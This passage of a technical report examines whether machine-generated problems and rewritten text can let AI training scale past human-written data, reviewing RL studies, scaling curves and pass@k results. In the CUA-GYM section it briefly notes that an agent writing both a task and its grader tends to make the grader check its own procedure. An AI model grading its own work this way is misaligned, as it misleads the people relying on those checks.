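However, the extra compute was small. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, so 1,100 GPU-hours is at most about 4 × 10^21 FLOP. This added only about 5 percent to the 1.5-billion-parameter model's earlier training. The restarted run shows that fresh tasks can end a plateau, but it was much too short to show how soon the next one would come.

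### Why most added problems teach nothing

Ximing Lu and David Acuna also led the MagicBeanStalk study, which tried the Golden Goose tasks on a much stronger student, gpt-oss-120b. This table gives its average over eight mathematics benchmarks, with answers limited to 16,000 tokens:

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 61.2% |
| All 78,000 human-sourced problems | 62.3% |
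| Golden Goose tasks | 63.1% |
| Human-sourced problems with mixed results | 67.0% |
| New problems from direct prompting | 66.8% |
| MagicBeanStalk problems | 69.8% |

Lu and colleagues used the Golden Goose tasks as published, without selecting those of suitable difficulty for this model, so that row understates what the method could do. The comparison between the fourth row and the last is fairer. Filtering out useless problems accounted for 5.8 of the 8.6 points gained, and adding synthetic problems accounted for the other 2.8. Studies that compare synthetic data with an unfiltered human set probably overstate the benefit of synthetic data, because filtering the human set would have produced some of the same gain.

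Directly asking a strong model for variations on a hard problem worked no better than filtering. Direct prompting produced 2,494 new problems from about 1,250 that gpt-oss-120b had failed in all eight attempts. Only 32 percent of the new problems gave mixed results and had a correct solution short enough to fit the limit, compared with 43 percent for MagicBeanStalk, which takes problems apart and rebuilds them. Many of the variations were also shallow. A judging model rated only 3 percent of the directly prompted problems highly for both novelty and keeping the original reasoning, compared with 20 percent of MagicBeanStalk's.

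The main reported gain depends heavily on the length limit. Before this training, the model scores 75.9 percent with 32,000 tokens per answer, and MagicBeanStalk adds only 1.5 points, so much of the improvement at 16,000 tokens probably came from learning to finish sooner. Training on the filtered human problems lowered the score by 3.9 points at the longer limit. On 47 harder competition problems, MagicBeanStalk still raised the score at 32,000 tokens from 16.2 to 27.1 percent, or about five more problems solved.

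Writing good problems takes little compute compared with a large reasoning run. In one test on 64 human problems, MagicBeanStalk used about 14.3 million tokens to produce 28 problems that were new, kept the original reasoning and had a suitable difficulty, or about half a million tokens per problem. A reasoning run of 10^26 FLOP would need roughly ten million such problems, which would take 5 × 10^12 tokens to produce at that rate. A model with 37 billion active parameters could generate those tokens using about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half a percent of the run's compute.

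Finding enough problems to start from looks harder. The 1,250 failed problems yielded about 1,440 usable new ones, little more than one each. At that rate, ten million new problems would require almost nine million hard human ones, unless the writer can produce many more good variants per problem or start from its own earlier output.

In finance, the same method produced about 42 problems from each expert question by retrieving dozens of other financial documents and rebuilding the question around their contents. The variety therefore depends on text that people wrote for other purposes. Training on the resulting problems raised Qwen3-4B's score from 32.4 to 39.3 percent on SecQue and from 65.9 to 68.3 percent on FinanceBench, two tests of financial analysis. Lu and colleagues don't report training on the expert questions alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from multiplying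 them.

### More problems or more kinds of problem

In all these experiments, adding more problems of a kind the model had mostly learned helped little, and problems of medium difficulty helped most. The evidence on the effect of variety is less consistent.

RESYN, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote programs that generate and check puzzles, gives the most direct test of whether variety helps. It kept the total at about 16,000 problems and changed only the number of programs they came from. After 400 training steps, Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.2 percent on Big-Bench Hard with 25 programs, 69.9 percent with 100 and 75.2 percent with 400. The most varied set led by 4 points, but 25 programs did better than 100, so the effect is either irregular or partly noise.

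Some of RESYN's gain also seems to come from a change in how the model approaches a question. Without examples in the prompt, training raised the score from 65.9 to 75.2 percent, a gain of 9.3 points. With three worked examples, the untrained model scored 70.4 percent and the trained one 73.2, a gain of 2.8 points. On a harder version of the benchmark, the trained model scored 14.3 percent, barely above the 13.1 percent from always giving the most common answer to each type of question. There was no comparison with training on human problems.

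Sancaktar and colleagues spread 20,000 synthetic problems over four kinds of task. Three were the same as in Absolute Zero, and the fourth was to find an input that makes a program fail its test. The mix led to better mathematics scores than 20,000 problems of one kind, and to a higher chance that at least one of ten coding attempts was right (pass@10). Average accuracy on a single coding attempt was slightly lower.

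*CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to models that operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. One AI agent set up a task's starting state and correct final state, while another wrote the grader without seeing how the first had done this. The separation matters because an agent that does both jobs tends to write a grader that checks its own procedure. The agents repeated their work until the grader could tell the two states apart. This produced 32,112 tasks in 110 environments, including 94 imitation web applications that agents had also built.

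Reinforcement learning on 10,858 of the tasks raised a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model from 54.5 to 62.1 percent on OSWorld-Verified, a test of desktop work, and a 397-billion-parameter model from 62.2 to 72.6 percent. On WebArena, whose websites weren't included in the training, the models gained 3.7 and 2.0 points respectively. The number of tasks did matter in this field. The smaller model reached a higher peak score with 12,000 tasks than with 3,000 or 1,400, though each size was run only once.

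Wang and colleagues also claim that more demonstrations can't replace a variety of environments, but their test doesn't establish this. With 3,000 demonstrations, going from 10 to 80 environments helped modestly, and doubling the demonstrations to 6,000 across the 80 environments helped more. They didn't try 6,000 demonstrations in 10 environments, which they would need to do to test the claim.

The clearest evidence against variety for its own sake comes from OpenThoughts, an open project on data for reasoning models. In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on sets of 31,600 questions with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The model averaged 41.3 percent across coding, mathematics and science tests when trained on the two best sources of coding questions, and 36.4 percent when trained on the 16 best. The extra sources were weaker, so adding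 variety also lowered the quality of the questions. New kinds of problems may help more in reinforcement learning, where the model has to find its own solutions instead of copying them.

Scores depended heavily on the source of the questions. Training on the best set of coding questions led to an average score of 38.8 percent, compared with 21.6 percent for the worst set. Whether a person or a machine had written the questions mattered much less. Training on the best machine-written mathematics set led to a score of 58.8 percent on mathematics tests, compared with 58.5 percent for the best human-written set.

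### Does performance grow with the logarithm of the data?

Wang and colleagues cite two software-repair datasets, SWE-smith and SWE-Gym, as evidence that performance grows log-linearly with the number of synthetic tasks, with no sign of levelling off at tens of thousands. Log-linear growth means that each doubling of the tasks adds the same number of points. This would help training compute grow faster than human-provided data, since machines can keep doubling the tasks, but neither dataset's own paper makes so strong a claim.

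In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected 2,438 repair tasks from 11 open-source projects, which took about 200 hours of human work. The tasks are real rather than synthetic. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 491 successful repairs by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software bugs, rose from 7.0 to 20.6 percent. Scores were still rising at 491 repairs. The "log-linear" trend they report is for the number of attempts the finished model makes at each test task, not the number of repairs it was trained on.

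*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) makes its own tasks by breaking working software. It has a model rewrite functions, makes random edits or undoes past improvements, and keeps a change if it makes a previously passing test fail. One person produced 50,000 tasks from 128 projects with about 20 hours of work, or 1.4 seconds per task, compared with five minutes for SWE-Gym. Human programmers still wrote the projects and their tests, which define what counts as a repair.

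Yang and colleagues trained a similar Qwen model on 5,016 successful repairs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which raised its score from 6.8 to 40.2 percent. Training on more repairs gave better results, but they tested only up to about 5,000, so the results don't show whether the gains would continue into the tens of thousands. In a smaller test with equal numbers of repairs, training on repairs of bugs made by random edits gave a score of 8.6 percent, close to the 9.2 percent from bugs made by undoing real improvements.

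*SWE-Dev* (2025) reports that accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of repair attempts used for training. It also reports that a much smaller, filtered set did almost as well, so part of the apparent growth in training data came from examples that added little. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports that artificial bugs are mostly logic errors and seldom include the mismatches between components that are common in large programs. Its remedy was to return to human material by taking tasks from 5,200 real projects.

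### How much of the gain comes from the teacher

In each of these experiments, a model stronger than the one in training helped to make the data:

| Experiment | Models trained | Remaining human material | Help from stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sancaktar and colleagues | 8 to 32 billion parameters | 25,000 contest problems, code snippets | Problems and reference programs |
| Golden Goose | 1.5 and 4 billion | Forum posts, textbooks, earlier problems | Gaps, wrong options and some solutions |
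| RESYN | 7 billion | Topic keywords | Puzzle generators and graders |
| MagicBeanStalk | 4 billion to gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek v4 Flash | Mathematics problems, finance questions and documents | Problems and answer keys |
| CUA-Gym | 35 and 397 billion | Software documentation, usage statistics | 3,578 demonstrations by Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| SWE-smith and SWE-Gym | 7 to 32 billion | Code projects with tests | Repairs to copy |

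Some of the gain may therefore come from distillation, which wouldn't help a leading developer. The problem is most serious for SWE-smith and SWE-Gym, whose main results come from training models to imitate a teacher model's work. When Pan and colleagues instead trained their general-purpose agent on its own successful repairs, it didn't improve. The same approach did improve a second, more tightly scripted agent.

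OpenThoughts shows how much the choice of teacher can matter. Guha and colleagues kept the coding questions the same and changed only the teacher, the model that solved them. The student's average score across all subjects was 44.2 percent with solutions from QwQ-32B, 42.3 percent with DeepSeek-R1 and 29.0 percent with Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus. The gap between the best and worst of these teachers is nearly as wide as the gap between the best and worst question sources. DeepSeek-R1 beats QwQ-32B on several of the tests but was the worse teacher, so a model's own scores are a poor guide to how well it teaches. Removing solutions that looked wrong didn't help, which suggests that the student was mostly learning a way of reasoning.

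A teacher model can also limit how hard the problems get. *CUA-GYM*'s final filter keeps only tasks that a teacher model can solve. The larger of its two trained models scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld-Verified, just below Claude Sonnet 4.6, which supplied the demonstrations and scored 72.9 percent.

Other results are hard to explain by copying alone. *CUA-GYM*'s smaller model scored about 53 percent after imitating Claude's demonstrations, slightly less than before, and reinforcement learning then raised its score to 62.1. In RESYN, training against answers that Claude had reasoned out raised the Big-Bench Hard score by 2.9 points, while training against Claude's checking programs raised it by 9.3. DeepSeek v4 Flash gained 5.4 points from MagicBeanStalk problems, even though under the 16,000-token limit it already scored at least as high as the three teachers whose scores Lu and colleagues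 report. But that limit penalises models that write long answers, so the teachers may still have been better at mathematics.

A leading developer would need the method to work when the teacher and student are equally strong. Absolute Zero met that condition, but with models of at most 14 billion parameters. The dice problem suggests how the method might work with a larger model. After reasoning at length, gpt-oss-120b wrote a problem that it failed three times out of four when reasoning briefly. A model given more time to think can apparently act as its own stronger teacher. But Sancaktar and colleagues trained only smaller models on the resulting problems, so their experiments don't show whether gpt-oss-120b would have learned from them.

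## How far reasoning keeps improving as training compute grows

Compute is growing faster than the supply of suitable problems, so a developer who keeps enlarging reasoning training will use much of the extra compute on problems the model has already seen. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how much this extra training improves a model. In most runs, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 others from the same collection. The problem set stayed the same size, so longer runs made more passes over it.

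### The S-shaped curve

In these runs the pass rate on unseen problems climbed slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off. Khatri and colleagues described this with the S-shaped curve that Bailey and colleagues later fitted to self-play. At compute C, a run has made this share of its total gain:

1 / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C_mid is again the midpoint, B is the steepness and A is the ceiling on the pass rate. The team's best recipe, ScaleRL, had an A of 0.61 and a B of about 2. When B is 2, a model has made 50 percent of its total gain at C_mid, 80 percent at twice that compute and 99 percent at ten times. Another tenfold increase could add at most the remaining 1 percent.

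Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run, then continued the run to 100,000 and found that the later scores were close to the curve's predictions. Based on the chips' rated speed, the whole run used at most about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 1% of 10^26.

Several changes raised the ceiling. The programs that generate rollouts and the programs that train on them compute slightly different token probabilities. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer reduced this mismatch and, in an early version of the recipe, raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches also helped, as did permanently dropping problems that the model solved at least 90 percent of the time. Raising the length limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model, using 17 billion parameters per token, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter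 model with a sixth of its RL compute. Other choices, such as how to scale the advantages, mostly changed how fast a run approached its ceiling.

These effects don't simply add up. When the team took the finished recipe and reversed one choice at a time, the ceiling hardly moved, and even three identical runs differed by about 0.02. The team also defined the curve for a fixed model and fixed training data and didn't vary the number of problems, so we can't tell from the curves how much higher the ceiling would be with ten times as many problems.

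A fitted ceiling can also be misleading if the run is short. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps. They fitted the scores with both the S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling. The two fits were nearly identical. When they continued to 350 steps, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while a second run, with 5,000 coding problems added, flattened as the S-shaped curve predicted. Cheng and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, both formulas approximate the same training process over a short range of compute. A good fit over such a range is therefore weak evidence for or against a ceiling.

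### Repeating problems and making more attempts

At 512 problems per step, even the longer of Cheng and colleagues' runs made fewer than four passes over the problems. Models can train on the same problems many more times without losing much accuracy. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) kept the total number of problem visits fixed and varied the number of distinct problems. Using a twenty-fifth of the problems and visiting each 25 times gave about the same final accuracy as visiting every problem once. At 100 visits per problem, the model overfitted.

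Repeating problems in reasoning training works far better than repeating text in pretraining, where repeated text loses half its value after roughly four to ten passes. This is probably because the model generates new rollouts each time it sees a problem, while a repeated page contains the same tokens. But reuse reduces the number of problems needed by a factor of about 25, and at fivefold growth a year, compute grows by that much in two years.

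ProRL, a recipe from NVIDIA for unusually long RL runs, shows what happens later on. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way improved for thousands of steps and levelled off by step 3,000. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, continued from there in two ways, making either the usual 16 attempts at each problem or 512:

| Continued training | Extra H100-hours | Mathematics | Coding | Puzzles |
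|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| 16 attempts per problem | 8,600 | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
| 512 attempts per problem | 11,100 | 63.0 | 54.2 | 63.1 |

The run with 512 attempts was ahead on all three scores after only 6,300 hours, partly because more attempts turn up rare successes, and the share of samples that the training could use rose from 41 to 62 percent. Larger groups also kept the chips busier and nearly doubled the speed of generation, so some of the advantage per hour comes from faster generation rather than better learning.

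So the method partly caused the plateau, as Liu and colleagues argue. But the extra training that remedied it took about half as much compute as the model had already received, and it added 1.3 points in mathematics and 2.2 in coding. The Golden Goose tasks that Lu and colleagues gave the same saturated model added twice as much in mathematics, and about as much in coding, with a tenth of the compute. The two papers may average their tests differently, but new problems seem to restart a stalled run with much less compute.

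### Does RL add ability or bring it out?

Even with enough problems, RL could be limited by what the model learned in pretraining. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score on a test is the average over its problems. Take a test with two problems. Before RL, the model solves one of them 30 percent of the time and the other 2 percent. After RL, it solves one 90 percent of the time and the other never.

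| Attempts (k) | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 50% |

RL has nearly tripled the model's single-attempt score but halved the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. This can happen because most groups of attempts at the harder problem contain no success, while training on the easier problem strengthens habits that may not suit the harder one.

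*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, coding and questions about images. RL-trained models led at k = 1, but their base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. During one run on 2,000 problems, pass@1 on the training set rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell steadily. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, beat its base model at every k tested. Yue and colleagues concluded that distillation introduces new ways of reasoning, while current RL mostly makes existing ones more frequent.

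If this held generally, it would be hard to keep improving models by growing training compute faster than human-provided data. More RL compute could raise a model's single-attempt accuracy towards what the base model achieves with hundreds of attempts, but raising that limit would take better pretraining, and probably more human text.

Lucky guesses make the evidence harder to interpret. An AIME problem has only 1,000 possible answers, so random guessing has a 23 percent chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts and a 64 percent chance in 1,024. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. These included 25 primary-school problems, and the base model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of them. The coding results are also hard to explain by guessing, because a program has to pass every test.

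The ProRL team replied that longer training on a wider range of tasks does lead to solutions that the base model can't find. Newer results from Cheng and colleagues partly support both sides. In mathematics, pass@1 usually rose and pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that Qwen seldom solved before training, RL on mathematics problems raised pass@1 from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and pass@1024 from 34 to 51 percent. On a set of coding contests, training on mathematics alone and training on mathematics plus code moved pass@1024 in opposite directions.

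Cheng and colleagues also compared the methods that the model used before and after RL, with 16 answers from each version to each of 240 questions. The average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7 percent of the answers after RL used a method missing from the base model's 16. For example, on one coding question the base model always compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 later answers used a binary search. But 16 answers can easily miss a rare method, so this doesn't prove that the model gained a new ability. A method that the base model uses in 5 percent of its answers would be missing from 44 percent of 16-answer samples.

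A rise in pass@1024 doesn't prove that the model learned to solve new problems either. If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from one in 10,000 to one in 100, pass@1024 goes from about 10 percent to nearly 100 percent, even though the model could already find the solution. In a case like this, whether the solution was already within reach hardly matters to the value of extra compute. The model has gained an ability in practice, because nobody would make 10,000 attempts at every problem.

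### Why gains on Qwen models can mislead

Much of this evidence comes from Alibaba's Qwen models, which respond to RL in odd ways. In 2025, researchers reported large gains in mathematics from training on a single problem, and gains in Qwen models even when the rewards were random. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so training must have strengthened tendencies the models already had. A large gain from a small experiment on Qwen is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the problems or the rewards.

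Test contamination can also make scores overstate a model's reasoning, both before and after RL. Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024, months after the 2024 AIME problems had appeared online, so its pretraining text may have contained the problems and their solutions. A base model that has partly memorized an answer will sometimes produce it, which raises its pass@k, and RL can then make the model produce it more often.

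Some of the findings hold for other models. Tan and colleagues repeated their experiments on Meta's Llama 3 models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the same formula fitted the results. However, the largest Llama model scored only about 50 percent on their mathematics test, compared with 59 percent for the largest Qwen. The effects on other subjects are less consistent. When Cheng and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 3 on the same mathematics problems as Qwen, many of its scores outside mathematics moved in the opposite direction from Qwen's.

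### Building new skills from old ones

Experimenters can rule out contamination by using an artificial language that a model can only have learned from them. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) made up such a language in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, using rules for shortening strings. One rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a". They pretrained a small model on chains of single steps like these, then used RL to reward it for reducing a long string to the correct letter. The model could write only 256 tokens, which was too few for the ordinary step-by-step solution to most of the test problems.

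On the two hardest of five levels, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in 1,024 attempts per problem. After RL, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge steps. For example, it turned "bae" directly into "a", which follows from the two rules above but never appeared as a single step in its training. These merged steps became common only after about 5,000 training iterations and became more common than single steps after about 12,500, so a short run would have ended before most of this change.

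Fine-tuning the model on its own correct attempts, as in STaR, improved it faster than RL at first but soon levelled off. A correct attempt may contain an invalid shortcut that still led to the right answer, and fine-tuning teaches the model to repeat that shortcut. RL also trains the model on its failed attempts, where invalid shortcuts are more common, and so makes them rarer.

This is good evidence that RL can build procedures that the base model practically never uses, but the limit it overcame was partly artificial, because the pretrained model knew every rule and might have solved the hard problems step by step with more room. Merged steps also emerged only if the pretraining data had taught the model to string single steps together. Abdulsalam and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B, a real language model, to simplify logic circuits. After RL, the model found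 solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before, and the shortcuts carried over to a type of circuit that the training had never required.

Other experiments on combining skills have had mixed results on how much RL can do alone. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69 percent on separate mathematical skills after RL, but almost always failed when a problem required two of them together. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, got better results on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. After RL, models could handle more numbers than they had trained on and write expressions with new structures, though some deeply nested ones remained difficult.

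*Select and Improve* (2026) offers a possible explanation for the disagreement. Its models had to solve chains of three to five small algebra problems, each using the previous answer. RL helped a lot if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-problem chains. Otherwise it gave no improvement, even though the models could solve each problem separately. RL could extend a skill the models already had in a simple form, but couldn't create one. The paper notes that this conflicts with work by Yuan and colleagues, in which models did learn to combine skills they had previously used only one at a time.

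Those starting examples can be synthetic. *Composition-RL* (2026) links existing problems so that the answer to one becomes an input to the next. Models trained on linked pairs did much better on chains of three problems than models trained on the original problems. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 69 percent instead of 40, and the 30-billion-parameter model scored 78 instead of 58. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills involved, but that training on those skills separately may not be enough for the combined tasks.

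Linking DeepSeek-R1's 26,000 mathematics problems in twos would give 676 million ordered pairs, far more than the ten million problems that a run of 10^26 FLOP might need. Linking also makes fairly easy problems hard again. A model that solves each of five problems 90 percent of the time will complete a chain of all five only 59 percent of the time. But the chain requires no mathematics beyond the original problems, so a model that always solves the individual problems may have little left to learn from it except how to keep track of results.

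A little outside help can be enough for problems that a model never solves. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured how many attempts a model needed for each training problem. Three times, they picked 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of 256 attempts or in the hard range below it, fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions, and then ran ordinary RL. Across five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RL alone lowered it by 0.5 points. About 60 solutions per model is very little data, but a leading developer would have to get them from people or from a much longer search.

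### The price of longer answers

RL also makes a model more expensive to use by teaching it to write longer answers, and much of the improvement can depend on that extra length. In Epoch AI's benchmark data, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 34 percentage points higher on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was probably the model it started from. The gain was only about 6 points at equal answer length, and the other 28 came from answers up to 30 times as long.

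| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points |

A developer pays for training once but pays for long answers every time someone uses the model. On these figures, RL is an expensive way to improve capability, because most of the improvement depends on long answers, and their total cost grows with the number of users.

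The split is less clean than it looks in the table. The older model couldn't have made good use of 30 times as many tokens, and the newer one learned to do so through RL, so the second column is also a result of training. The comparison also covers only one step between two models, so it is weak evidence of what another tenfold increase in RL compute would do. In Khatri and colleagues' runs, accuracy kept rising for a long time under a fixed limit on answer length, although answers may have grown longer within that limit.

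Part of RL's appeal was that it initially took little compute. Khatri and colleagues put the RL compute of DeepSeek-R1-Zero at 3.75 percent of its pretraining compute, so RL on that model could grow about 27-fold before it matched pretraining. From there, another tenfold increase in RL would multiply total compute by more than five. If the straight-line fits are right, that increase would add only as many points as the previous tenfold increase did. The compute required limits how far developers can scale RL, but they can keep scaling without more human data, because longer answers and longer runs use more compute without anyone writing new text.

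### What sets the ceiling

RL can keep improving agents steadily as compute grows when problems never run out. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents from scratch on two video games, Starpilot and Craftax, whose levels a program generates. They gave the agents Elo ratings, as in chess, based on which of two agents did better on the same level. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, so an agent would beat one trained with a tenth of the compute roughly four times out of five. The trend was steady enough to predict results at up to a hundred times the compute of the smaller experiments.

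People wrote the games once, and the further improvement came from compute. But an Elo score has no maximum, so it can keep rising while the game score improves less and less. The largest run also used only 10^19 FLOP, and Zheng and colleagues doubt that every environment has such a law. In language-model training, generated problems would also have to keep introducing new kinds of reasoning, and self-play systems have struggled to generate problems that do.

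The training method, the supply of problems and the base model can each limit how much a training run improves reasoning, and improving one helps only until another becomes the limit. Better methods need no human data, but a fix such as the one to numerical precision works only once. Machines can supply more problems, within the limits already described. Of the three, the base model depends most on human text.

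Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, varied pretraining and RL together to measure how the gains from RL depend on pretraining. They used chess so that they could train dozens of small models with little compute. They pretrained the models on records of human games, then trained them with RL on puzzles with a single best move. Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, and those pretrained on more human games gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. A language model with a billion parameters, pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, showed the same pattern in mathematics.

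On hard chess puzzles, RL sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that the model had initially given less than a 5 percent chance, but it also reinforced wrong moves. This helps explain why pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models and why more pretraining often raised it further than more RL did.

RL should still take a growing share of the budget. In Shen and colleagues' fit, the best share for RL rises from about 20 percent of total compute for a model with 50 million parameters to 28 percent for one with 680 million. The rest goes to pretraining, at close to the usual ratio of tokens to parameters. Since the optimal amount of text grows with the square root of pretraining compute, moving 28 percent of a budget to RL reduces the text the model needs by only 15 percent. Chess has plenty of recorded games, so this is the best split when human data is plentiful. If text runs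 out, more of the budget will have to go to RL, and each tenfold increase in RL compute will probably improve reasoning less than it would have with a base model trained on more text.

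## Machine-generated reasoning as pretraining text

Pretraining still takes most of the compute in the training runs described so far, and RL builds on the pretrained model. If all pretraining text has to come from people, most of the compute still depends on human writing, however many problems machines generate for RL.

A model can turn a human document into new pretraining text by rewriting it in another style, deriving questions and answers from it, or writing out reasoning the author left unstated. All three methods start from human text, which helps prevent the loss of variety seen in model collapse.

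### Rewriting web pages

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models to find out which data mixtures help. They used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to rewrite Common Crawl pages, either as clear encyclopedia-style prose or as questions and answers, and to write textbook chapters from keywords. They then trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens.

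With larger amounts of training data, a mixture of one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rewritten text alone was no faster than web text, and textbook chapters alone were clearly worse. In a finer search, the best share of rewritten text settled at around 30 percent. Rewrites by Llama 3 8B worked better than those by a 3-billion-parameter version, but those by the 70-billion-parameter version were no better and sometimes worse.

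The speed-up probably overstates what a leading developer would gain, because the web text was unfiltered and rewriting did some of the cleaning that developers already do with filters. The supply of human-written text also wasn't fixed, since each rewrite started from a page in the same huge archive. Larger models tolerated less synthetic text than smaller ones.

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, started from pages already filtered for educational value and included the compute spent on rewriting:

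total compute = 6ND + 4N_r·R·D

N is the size of the trained model, D is the number of training tokens, N_r is the size of the rewriter, and R is the share of the training text it rewrites. The second term covers reading each page and writing a new version of about the same length. If the rewriter is as large as the trained model, rewriting 32 percent of the text adds about 21 percent to the compute.

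The best share for predicting general text rose from under 10 percent at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 32 percent at 10^22, close to the figure Kang and colleagues found. For mathematics and code, it rose to 100 percent. The rewriter, SmolLM2-1.7B, had trained on better mathematics and code than the web pages contained, so its rewrites probably passed on some of that knowledge. But the rewriter's ability wasn't a strict limit. A model trained with a tenth of the rewriter's compute predicted 10 of 16 kinds of text better than the rewriter did, although slightly worse on average.

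### Questions built from web pages

Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, describe SynthLLM, which turns web pages about mathematics into exercises. It writes questions in three ways:

1. It extracts the questions that a page already contains and writes similar ones.
2. It lists the page's topics and concepts, picks some at random and writes questions that combine them.
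3. It links about 32,000 topics and 200,000 concepts in a graph according to how often they appear on the same page. A random walk through the graph picks related concepts, perhaps going from curvature to the arc length of a curve. SynthLLM then finds the two pages that best match these concepts and writes questions based on both.

Qin and colleagues generated 7.4 million questions with answers, or 4.5 billion tokens, from 520,000 pages. One open model wrote the questions and another answered them, and nobody checked the answers. They fine-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on increasingly large portions of the set. They present synthetic data as an alternative to pretraining text, but their experiment tests fine-tuning, a later stage of training.

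The results followed what they call the rectified scaling law:

L(D) = B / (D_l + D^β) + E

L is the error rate on the MATH benchmark, D is the number of synthetic tokens, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited data. D_l represents what the model learned in pretraining. With no synthetic data, the error is B/D_l + E, so a model that learned more mathematics in pretraining starts with a lower error. The exponent β sets how quickly the error falls.

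Curves fitted to the smaller portions correctly predicted the accuracy from the full set. Qin and colleagues then extended them much further:

| Synthetic tokens | 3-billion model | 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 billion (measured) | 60.0% | 71.3% |
| 50 billion (predicted) | 74.7% | 78.6% |
| 300 billion (predicted) | 80.9% | 81.6% |
| 1 trillion (predicted) | 83.1% | 82.6% |
| 4 trillion (predicted) | 84.4% | 83.2% |

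From these curves they conclude that gains level off near 300 billion tokens and that larger models need less data, with the 8-billion model close to its best after 1 trillion tokens and the 3-billion model after 4 trillion. Both conclusions are weak because 300 billion tokens is 67 times the size of the largest measured set, and 4 trillion is almost 900 times its size. On the extrapolated curves, the smaller model also overtakes the larger one at a trillion tokens, which is more likely an error in the extrapolation than a real advantage of being small.

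A smaller SynthLLM experiment is more relevant to stretching a limited supply of text. Qin and colleagues generated up to 150 questions from each of only 2,000 pages. When they combined concepts to make the questions, accuracy was still rising at 300,000 questions. It had levelled off by then when they only rephrased the questions found on the pages or adapted them to different fictional people.

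Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Generating More Help?*, are less encouraging about squeezing more out of a fixed source. They held about 1,800 mathematics and 2,000 physics questions fixed, along with the teacher model that solved them, and trained students on between 1 and 32 correct solutions per question. Accuracy followed

P(r) ≈ P_max − A·r^(−α)

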